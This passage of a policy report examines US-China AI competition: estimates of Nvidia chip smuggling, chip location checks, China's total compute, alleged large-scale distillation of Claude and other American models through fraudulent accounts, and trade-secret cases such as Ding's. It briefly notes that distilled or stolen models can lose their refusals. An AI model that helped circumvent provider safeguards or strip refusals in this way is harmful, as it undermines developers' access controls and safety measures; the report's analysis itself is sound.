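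The Commerce Department's stated reason for blacklisting Megaspeed and the other companies was a "significant risk" that they would be or become involved in diversion, according to the rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The blacklisting doesn't establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied diverting any chips, as Liang (2026) reported in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

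In December, prosecutors added Shao to the case against Liaw and Chang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that he coordinated shipments of Nvidia's chips to China and used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers, some with ties to the Chinese military. Shao is also a fugitive.

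Supermicro stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. Prosecutors say Liaw got around this by asking Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and that he texted Sun that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If the message is authentic, at least one senior person at Supermicro knew who the servers were for.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with American export rules, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). By early December no court had ruled on whether Megaspeed diverted any chips. The charges don't account for the 50,000 missing chips, because those were among Megaspeed's recorded imports, whereas Shao allegedly hid his orders behind other companies.

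### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving lawful supply chains. Its researchers listed twelve cases from indictments and news reports, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then made one adjustment for allegations that are false or chips that never arrived, and another for smuggling that nobody has detected. In simplified form:

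smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged compute reached China, the result depends on the detection rate as follows:

| Detection rate | Calculation | H100-equivalents smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.80 | about 176,000 |
| 25% | 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 | 564,000 |
| 10% | 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10 | about 1.4 million |

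The estimate varies eightfold across the rows, although the evidence about actual chips is the same in each. Epoch's own calculation discounts each case separately and draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Its median for this method is about 530,000, close to the middle row.

Epoch's central guess for the detection rate is 25%. No one has measured the rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch based its guess on the rates it uses for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the range as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. With an upper limit of 60%, the lowest figure in the table would be 235,000 instead of 176,000.

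The 25% detection rate comes from tax evasion and may not suit this market. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the alleged compute, and a scheme that moves billions of dollars of servers is harder to hide than a false tax return. Dividing by 25% means assuming that undiscovered smuggling is three times as large as what journalists and prosecutors have found. If most of the big schemes are already known, that assumption is too high. But investigations can stay secret for a long time. The one into Megaspeed began in 2024, and the government released details only in November 2026, so there may well be others like it.

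The two largest cases may also overlap. Epoch counted them separately because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. Prosecutors have since alleged that the men in the Supermicro case were buying partly for Megaspeed. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were already in the Supermicro total, the alleged compute would fall from 282,000 to 171,000, and the middle row of the table would be 342,000. An overlap that large is unlikely, because the missing chips seem to have come from other suppliers, but the new charges make some overlap more plausible than it was in April.

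Epoch's second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges give about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch's central assumption is that dealers handle 82% of the trade, which brings the total to about 146,000. Its combined estimate for that year is higher, at 169,000, partly because a few very large dealers pull up the average.

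The Financial Times reported that dealers sold over $1 billion worth of smuggled chips between April and July 2025, while Washington was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20. One company, Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million of that. But reporters can rarely tell how much an individual dealer sells. Dealers may exaggerate to attract customers, and a reporter could count the same shipment more than once if several dealers offer it.

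The dealer method gives a cumulative median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch blended the two methods, with more weight on the first, to get its final figure of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The blended figure is nearer the higher one because both distributions have long upper tails, which raise the median when one averages them.)

Averaging also makes the final interval narrower than either method's own. That is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but both methods depend on newspaper investigations, and reporters may have noticed the same large schemes from both ends. Averaging would not remove an error that affects both methods, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

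### Comparison with other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk added its own simulation for 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

Epoch's median is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its chip count is only 23% higher, at 466,000 against 378,000. The rest of the gap arises because Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which count as two or more H100s each, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. Epoch has some evidence for its view, since the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model.

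ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 as its starting point, and Epoch copied much of its dealer method from CNAS, so the three estimates don't independently confirm one another. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or how much they sell, all three would be wrong.

New evidence can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000, after the Supermicro charges became public. Another criminal case could have a similar effect.

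### Enforcement and location checks

Jensen Huang told Congress in early December that Nvidia had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. A week later, prosecutors announced the charges against Shao. Nvidia responded to the leaked records by saying that its "policy is to comply" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). The company says it is cooperating with the government. It has delayed its quarterly report to regulators while it examines possible export violations, according to The Straits Times. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, has said there is no evidence that Huang broke the law.

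Nvidia may well have had no direct evidence of smuggling, but it had counted 50,000 fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported, and it had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. It also had little commercial reason to investigate further, since it earns the same from a chip wherever the buyer takes it.

American authorities have brought more cases over the past year. In March 2026, besides the Supermicro charges, prosecutors accused three people of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Few cases have yet produced firm numbers. Epoch AI lists twelve cases and cites a plea deal as evidence of the chips' arrival in China for only one of them, against a company called Hao Global. That case involved 1,776 H100s, or 0.6% of the alleged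 total.

Prosecution also has limited reach, because two of the three defendants in the December indictment are abroad and American courts can do little about dealers in China who aren't breaking Chinese law. Stopping the chips before they leave South-East Asia would be more effective, but Supermicro's auditors had already tried to inspect the servers, and the ones they saw were allegedly dummies.

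A computer can check a chip's location in a way that a dummy can't pass. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2025, would require controlled chips to have some means of verifying where they are. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is

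distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the answer comes back in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by adding a delay, but can't make it seem closer without getting the secret key out of the hardware.

The check can't locate a chip that its owner has disconnected, because the chip won't respond. A chip that is broken or still in its box won't respond either, so an exporter would need a rule for how long a customer's chips could go without responding before it stopped further deliveries. A slow network could also make an honest customer look suspicious, unless there are trusted servers near each large data centre.

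Even an imperfect check might have limited the alleged Supermicro scheme. Company-1 placed its orders over two years, so if the servers it bought in 2024 had not responded to a check, the much larger shipments of 2025 could have been stopped. The main objection to compulsory tracking is that it would give Chinese officials, who already distrusted the H20, another argument for buying from Huawei. That objection matters for licensed sales to China, but hardly for chips that were never supposed to go there.

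### China's total compute

ChinaTalk made the most complete public count and estimated each source of compute separately. The table gives ChinaTalk's figures in H100-equivalents and adds what the earlier estimates for Huawei and Nvidia suggest about 2026.

| Source | Median, to about the end of 2025 | 90% range | Additions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | about 880,000 from Huawei, plus other makers |
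| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | about 80,000 H200s by late October |
| Smuggled | 452,000 (Epoch AI: 660,000) | 194,000 to 1.3 million (Epoch AI: 290,000 to 1.6 million) | unknown |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | unknown |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. The estimate for rented chips is the least reliable, because it includes a multiplier for unreported deals and is twice what the Institute for Progress's figure of a quarter would imply for a total of two million. ChinaTalk also doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That seems mistaken, since most of the data in a training run moves between chips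 at the same site, and Alibaba reportedly already trains models on rented chips.

Two other figures suggest that the total is roughly right. Nick Corvino, a second ChinaTalk analyst, made a separate estimate based on the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, excluding rented ones. It isn't clear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

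ChinaTalk compared its total with an Epoch estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which gives China about 14%. ChinaTalk did not estimate an American total, but subtracting China's compute leaves about 17 million for the United States and all other countries together. The American advantage was therefore at most about six to one at the end of 2025. Across ChinaTalk's range of estimates, that maximum varies from three to one to ten to one. This is far smaller than the gap in chip production, because China also imports, smuggles and rents chips.

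China's 14% share will be hard to maintain. Nvidia and Huawei together should produce about 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so China would need about 3.4 million of them. Huawei's output and the H200s delivered so far come to less than a million. Smaller Chinese chipmakers, smugglers and foreign data centres would have to supply the other 2.4 million, more than three times what Epoch thinks smugglers brought in during 2024 and 2025 combined.

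## Training Chinese models on the output of American ones

Chinese laboratories have much less compute than American ones, yet their models are only months behind. Some American officials think the main reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese companies do distil American models, and there is fairly good evidence that they do it on a large scale. It is much less clear how far behind they would be if they stopped.

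### How distillation works

A developer starts with a set of questions, has a "teacher" model answer them, throws out the bad answers and trains a "student" model on the rest.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying too much on this method could stifle original research. Reuters reviewed their paper and more than 300 other Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of compute because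 they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

The training step resembles ordinary training. The student sees the question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and predicts the next token. For an answer of T tokens, training reduces the loss

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ)

where p(yₜ) is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote at position t. A token to which the student gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the sum, while one at 90% adds only 0.11. The student therefore lowers its loss by becoming more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities that the teacher gave to every other token, but an outsider usually gets only the text.

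Filtering matters because the student will learn the teacher's mistakes too. A developer can check a mathematical answer against a known solution, or run code to see if it works. For other questions, a strong model can grade the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the ones that score well.

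The most valuable outputs include the American model's reasoning as well as its final answers. A model trained on that reasoning can learn to imitate the method, whereas one trained only on the answers has to learn how to reach them without examples. This is why American companies often hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

Distillation is generally uncontroversial. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academics use it in research. It becomes contentious when a company trains a competing model on a rival's outputs without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict this, with some exceptions, and so do Anthropic's. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. This probably broke OpenAI's terms, unless an exception applied, because Qwen competes with OpenAI's models.

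The most serious American accusations are that companies not only broke terms of service but also opened thousands of accounts under false identities and collected millions of answers, compared with the 5,000 the Shanghai researchers needed.

### What the American companies have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the three companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and working through long tasks.

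In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. Either Alibaba's use of Claude rose very fast that summer, or Anthropic found accounts it had missed. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

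In the September report, which covered seven Chinese laboratories, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained passwords or confidential company documents, and the customers probably did not know that an American company was receiving them. If the allegation is true, a person who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service may sometimes have been testing Claude. Tests of the published weights would not be affected.

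Anthropic hasn't published the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check its counts, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But some of its evidence is specific. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training its model, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers switch to new models too, so the move proves little by itself, but the campaign's timing also matched MiniMax's public product plans.

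The House Select Committee on the CCP collected similar reports by other American companies. OpenAI said that most of the hostile distillation it had seen appeared to come from China, and some from Russia. It also told the committee that DeepSeek's R1 had "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with OpenAI's models. Google reported a sharp rise in attempts to distil Gemini, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but said the attempts did not come only from China.

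R1's predecessor, V3, often identified itself as ChatGPT. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) treats this as a sign of how much of V3's training data came from OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages could learn to identify itself as ChatGPT even if no one at DeepSeek had queried OpenAI's models.

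### How much text this is

Sixteen million exchanges produce less text than one might expect. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

- Text collected: 16 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens
- Share of the training set: 32 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.2%

No single laboratory had all of this text. The table applies the same assumptions to each one's reported exchanges with Claude.

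| Laboratory | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Tokens | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek (14 days in July) | September 2026 | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.2% |
| Moonshot (May to July) | September 2026 | 23 million | 46 billion | 0.3% |
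| Alibaba (May to July) | September 2026 | 151 million | 302 billion | 2% |

The 2,000-token figure is a guess. An exchange in a long coding task can be many times longer, though much of it may repeat earlier parts of the conversation. Even if the average were 10,000 tokens, only Alibaba's share would be above 2%.

If distillation matters, then, it must be because of the text's quality and when the developer uses it. Developers first train a model on ordinary text, which makes up most of its training data and teaches it language and facts. In later stages, they use far smaller sets of carefully chosen examples to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. A few billion tokens from Claude would be a trivial addition to the first stage but a large one to the later stages.

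Training on the collected answers also takes little computing power. By the rule of thumb at the start of this report, training a 100-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²² operations, or 80 minutes on 10,000 H100s. The same chips would need about 26 days for a main training run on 15 trillion tokens. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and that it therefore strengthens the case for export controls. The main run and any reinforcement learning that follows do require such chips, but imitating the answers adds very little to a laboratory's need for them.

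### What a student can learn

Experiments have shown that a small amount of well-chosen text can greatly improve a model. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models, and chose the best 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on those 1,000 examples raised its score on 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition from 27% to 50%. Training on 1,000 random examples raised it to only 37%. Training on all 59,000 raised it to 53%, only slightly higher than with the selected 1,000.

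*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same size of Qwen model. Large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher, brought the model to 47% on the same competition, while training on 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1 brought it to 73%. For a small model, distillation worked better and took less computing power. But the distilled model still did worse than R1 itself, which scored 80%, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits of AI may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

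Both experiments are limited by their use of Qwen, which was already a capable model with plenty of mathematics in its training. The examples may have mostly taught it to use what it had already learned, and a weak model would probably gain less. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its confident style well enough to impress human judges, but hardly improved on tasks that those answers didn't cover.

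Anthropic reports broader gains from its own research. It says a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. It also says that fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected can bring "significant uplift" in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave no scores, so the size of the gains is unclear. The difference from the 2023 result could well be real, since today's student models copy long chains of reasoning and are much stronger to begin with.

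A distilled model is unlikely to inherit the teacher's refusals to help with dangerous requests, at least if the developer collects only useful answers.

### Washington's accusations and Beijing's reply

The American government took up the companies' complaints in April 2026. In a memo released shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, TechRadar reported.

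In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They counted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since late 2024. Billions of tokens would be well under 1% of a large training set, so the volume alone can't show that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

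China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Lawfare reported that the Chinese embassy had called the April accusations "pure slander". Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

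Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. American and Chinese regulators discussed distillation in Chengdu in July, and an American official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no firm commitments.

The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and the American researchers who trained Qwen on Gemini's reasoning used it too. But this doesn't answer the accusation about false accounts. Beijing does encourage distillation at home. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy package for AI in manufacturing that included guidance supporting the technique. But AsiaOne found no Chinese government document telling companies to distil American models.

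### How much of the catching up it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security takes a middle position, saying that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

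The performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is hard to explain by imitation alone. Anthropic says most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Claude Opus models. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, and a model that only imitates another shouldn't beat it so often. Moonshot chose which results to publish and may have also trained Kimi K3 on the output of other models, but it probably improved the model in other ways too, such as reinforcement learning. Distillation could still have given that training a much better starting point.

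Chinese developers can benefit from American models in other ways than copying their answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal systems for developing models and to help with research on model design. If an engineer uses Claude to write code faster, no filter for training data would reveal that help.

The best test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation would be to cut off their access to American models and see whether they fall further behind. Something like this may now be happening, since American defences against distillation reportedly contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But the new limits on renting chips also threatened that model, so this case can't separate the effect of losing access to American models from that of losing compute. Lawfare cites the late release of DeepSeek V4 as evidence that chip restrictions are holding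 Chinese developers back, which would be hard to explain if distillation could replace compute.

### Whether a steady lag points to copying

Mahmood infers the importance of distillation more indirectly, from China's lag, which has stayed at a few months since early 2025. On this view, Chinese developers distil each new American model and release their own a few months later. MiniMax's quick switch to a new version of Claude shows that at least one company followed such a cycle.

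However, a steady lag would also appear if nobody copied anything. Suppose that a model's ability depends on its developer's effective compute, meaning hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that this grows G-fold a year in both countries. If the leader has k times as much as the follower, then

lag in months = 12 × log k ÷ log G

In this formula, the lag stays constant unless k or G changes. Estimates of total compute allow for an American advantage of at most about six to one at the end of 2025. With that advantage and tenfold growth a year, the lag is just over nine months. With twentyfold growth, it is about seven months, which matches the average that Mahmood cites.

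How companies choose release dates could have a similar effect. A company has little reason to launch an obsolete model, so it may keep training until the model looks competitive with recent American releases.

American companies fall behind by similar amounts. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier in December 2026, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024. Neither is among the six companies that the security agencies accused. China's lag hasn't been very steady either, since Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model at release fell from 130 days to 64 in less than two years.

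The size of the lag is better evidence for Mahmood's view than its steadiness. Lin Junyang, formerly of Alibaba, said that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute. With tenfold growth, the formula gives a lag of one to two years, several months longer than any recent estimate. Distillation is an obvious candidate to explain the difference, but so are published research and clever engineering, and the formula can't separate their effects. Mahmood may well be right that America's lead would be larger without distillation, but the pattern of releases doesn't show how much larger.

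### The legal position

Distillation itself isn't illegal. A company that breaks another's terms of service can face a civil lawsuit, but an American court would struggle to enforce a judgment against a laboratory in China. Using stolen credit cards or login details is a crime regardless of what the user asks the model.

In 2026, members of the House introduced the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act to discourage the practice. Existing law doesn't cover it well. American copyright protects only works with human authors, and a model's answer usually has none. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, and it is hard to argue that answers sold to the public are secret. A company would have a stronger trade secret claim over reasoning that it deliberately hides.

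The House committee admits that some of the conduct falls into gaps that current law "does not always reach cleanly". It wants the State Department to refer suitable cases to prosecutors under the laws on economic espionage and computer fraud, and Congress to treat "adversarial distillation" as a controlled transfer of technology. Its definition would cover getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid using a model's outputs to build a competitor.

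Any one of these conditions would be enough, so the last could make the definition too broad. A university group with an honest, paid account could fall under it for training a small model on a few thousand answers, if the model counted as a competitor under the provider's terms. A law limited to false identities and stolen credentials would cover the large campaigns that Anthropic describes but not most academic research.

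The committee also asked BIS to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List. This would make it harder for them to obtain American goods but may not stop them from distilling American models. BIS added Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, to the list in January 2025, but according to Anthropic, Zhipu was collecting Claude's reasoning through 273 fraudulent accounts in June 2026.

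## Espionage and stolen trade secrets

Distillation gives a Chinese laboratory only a model's answers, but a thief inside an American company could take the model itself, the research behind it or the plans of the data centre where it was trained. Nobody has publicly shown that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model, though some people in the industry believe it happens regularly. Courts have found that research and chipmaking secrets were stolen, but they have rarely found proof that the Chinese state was behind the thefts.

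### Model weights

Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the model. Mahmood told Congress that Chinese hackers could immediately use a stolen model in weapons, surveillance or cyberattacks without paying to train it. They could also train it to stop refusing requests. A laboratory that distils American models would gain even more from a stolen model, because it could query the model unnoticed and see both the reasoning that the companies hide and the probability the model gives to every possible token.

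The thief would still need as much compute as the owner to run the model for each answer. Alperovitch (2026) argued in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, for the same hearing, that compute is the "binding constraint" in the contest with China. If a thief copied the model on the day of its release, China's lag would fall to zero and then grow by a day every day, because the weights don't include the training data or methods needed to build a successor. Stolen weights would also suit a spy agency better than a business, which could hardly sell the model openly because its owner would probably recognise it.

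The size of a model's weights helps defenders a little. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours, but a thief who keeps to 10 megabits per second to avoid notice needs more than nine days. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights. It also said the safeguards it was introducing were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

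Outside assessments are more pessimistic. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, listed 38 ways to attack a laboratory and concluded that no company could yet withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Mahmood called current protection "likely insufficient" and cited a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which insiders said that hostile states regularly steal frontier weights. Researchers at one American laboratory reportedly joke that it should call itself "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China is probably spying on everything it does.

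These are beliefs and jokes from people the report doesn't name. Mahmood had good reason to tell Congress about a confirmed Chinese theft of model weights, but he didn't have one to cite. His example of Chinese hackers targeting an AI developer is a set of deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff, which shows only that they tried.

### Research secrets and the Ding case

Research secrets include model designs, training methods and the engineering that makes thousands of chips work together. They are harder to use than model weights but also harder to guard, because many employees need them and can memorize some of them.

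The best documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives "more than two thousand pages", which may include only pages containing trade secrets.

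The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, its network cards, and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. This information could be valuable in China, where Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. But a thief would still need a factory able to make Google's chips, or would have to rewrite the software for different ones.

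In 2022 Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company, Rongshu, and by early 2023 he was founding another, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Prosecutors charged him with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. The espionage charge carries up to 15 years in prison instead of 10, and requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

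In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence that Ding had applied for a government talent programme in Shanghai and planned to work with two state-controlled bodies came from the autumn of 2023, months after his last upload. Ding's December download came later, but prosecutors had not argued to the jury that it was a theft in itself.

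Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Mahmood had told Congress in April that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers led to the thefts, but the Justice Department announcement he cited for this doesn't mention such an encounter.

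There is no public evidence that anyone used the files. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed them on. In a sentencing memo reported by MLex (2026), his lawyers cited the judge's finding that he never built a product from the files and seemed unable to get his company running. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign state.

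On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports a fine of $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000 in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*.

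### Chipmaking secrets

Making a memory chip takes hundreds of steps, each with its own temperatures, gases and timings, and a company may spend years finding settings that work. A rival that steals this recipe avoids much of that trial and error, but it still needs the machines and has to adjust the recipe to its own equipment until enough chips work.

The strongest public evidence that a Chinese company used stolen technology comes from South Korea. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over a newer Samsung process. They allege that one former employee copied hundreds of steps by hand, and that CXMT adapted them to make China's first memory chips of that generation in 2023. CXMT had local government funding, but the defendants came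 from South Korea's chip industry, not the Chinese government.

If the allegations are true, theft gave CXMT a faster start in making the ordinary memory dies that are stacked to build high-bandwidth memory. But most of its finished stacks reportedly still fail, so it has a lot to learn about assembling them.

In an early case, a California jury found in 2009 that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets, and SMIC settled by giving TSMC $200 million and a shareholding. This was a commercial lawsuit, and TSMC didn't try to prove that Beijing had ordered the misuse. The Sophgo affair was about TSMC making dies for a forbidden customer, not about stolen secrets. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, allegedly to help a Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, rather than a Chinese one.

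ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against Xtal, a Californian company founded by former ASML employees. ASML rejected press reports that the case involved Chinese state espionage. It later warned that a Beijing company linked to Xtal was selling products that might infringe ASML's rights. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, but said the loss was not material. Neither case established that the Chinese state was involved, or that the data helped anyone in China build a lithography machine.

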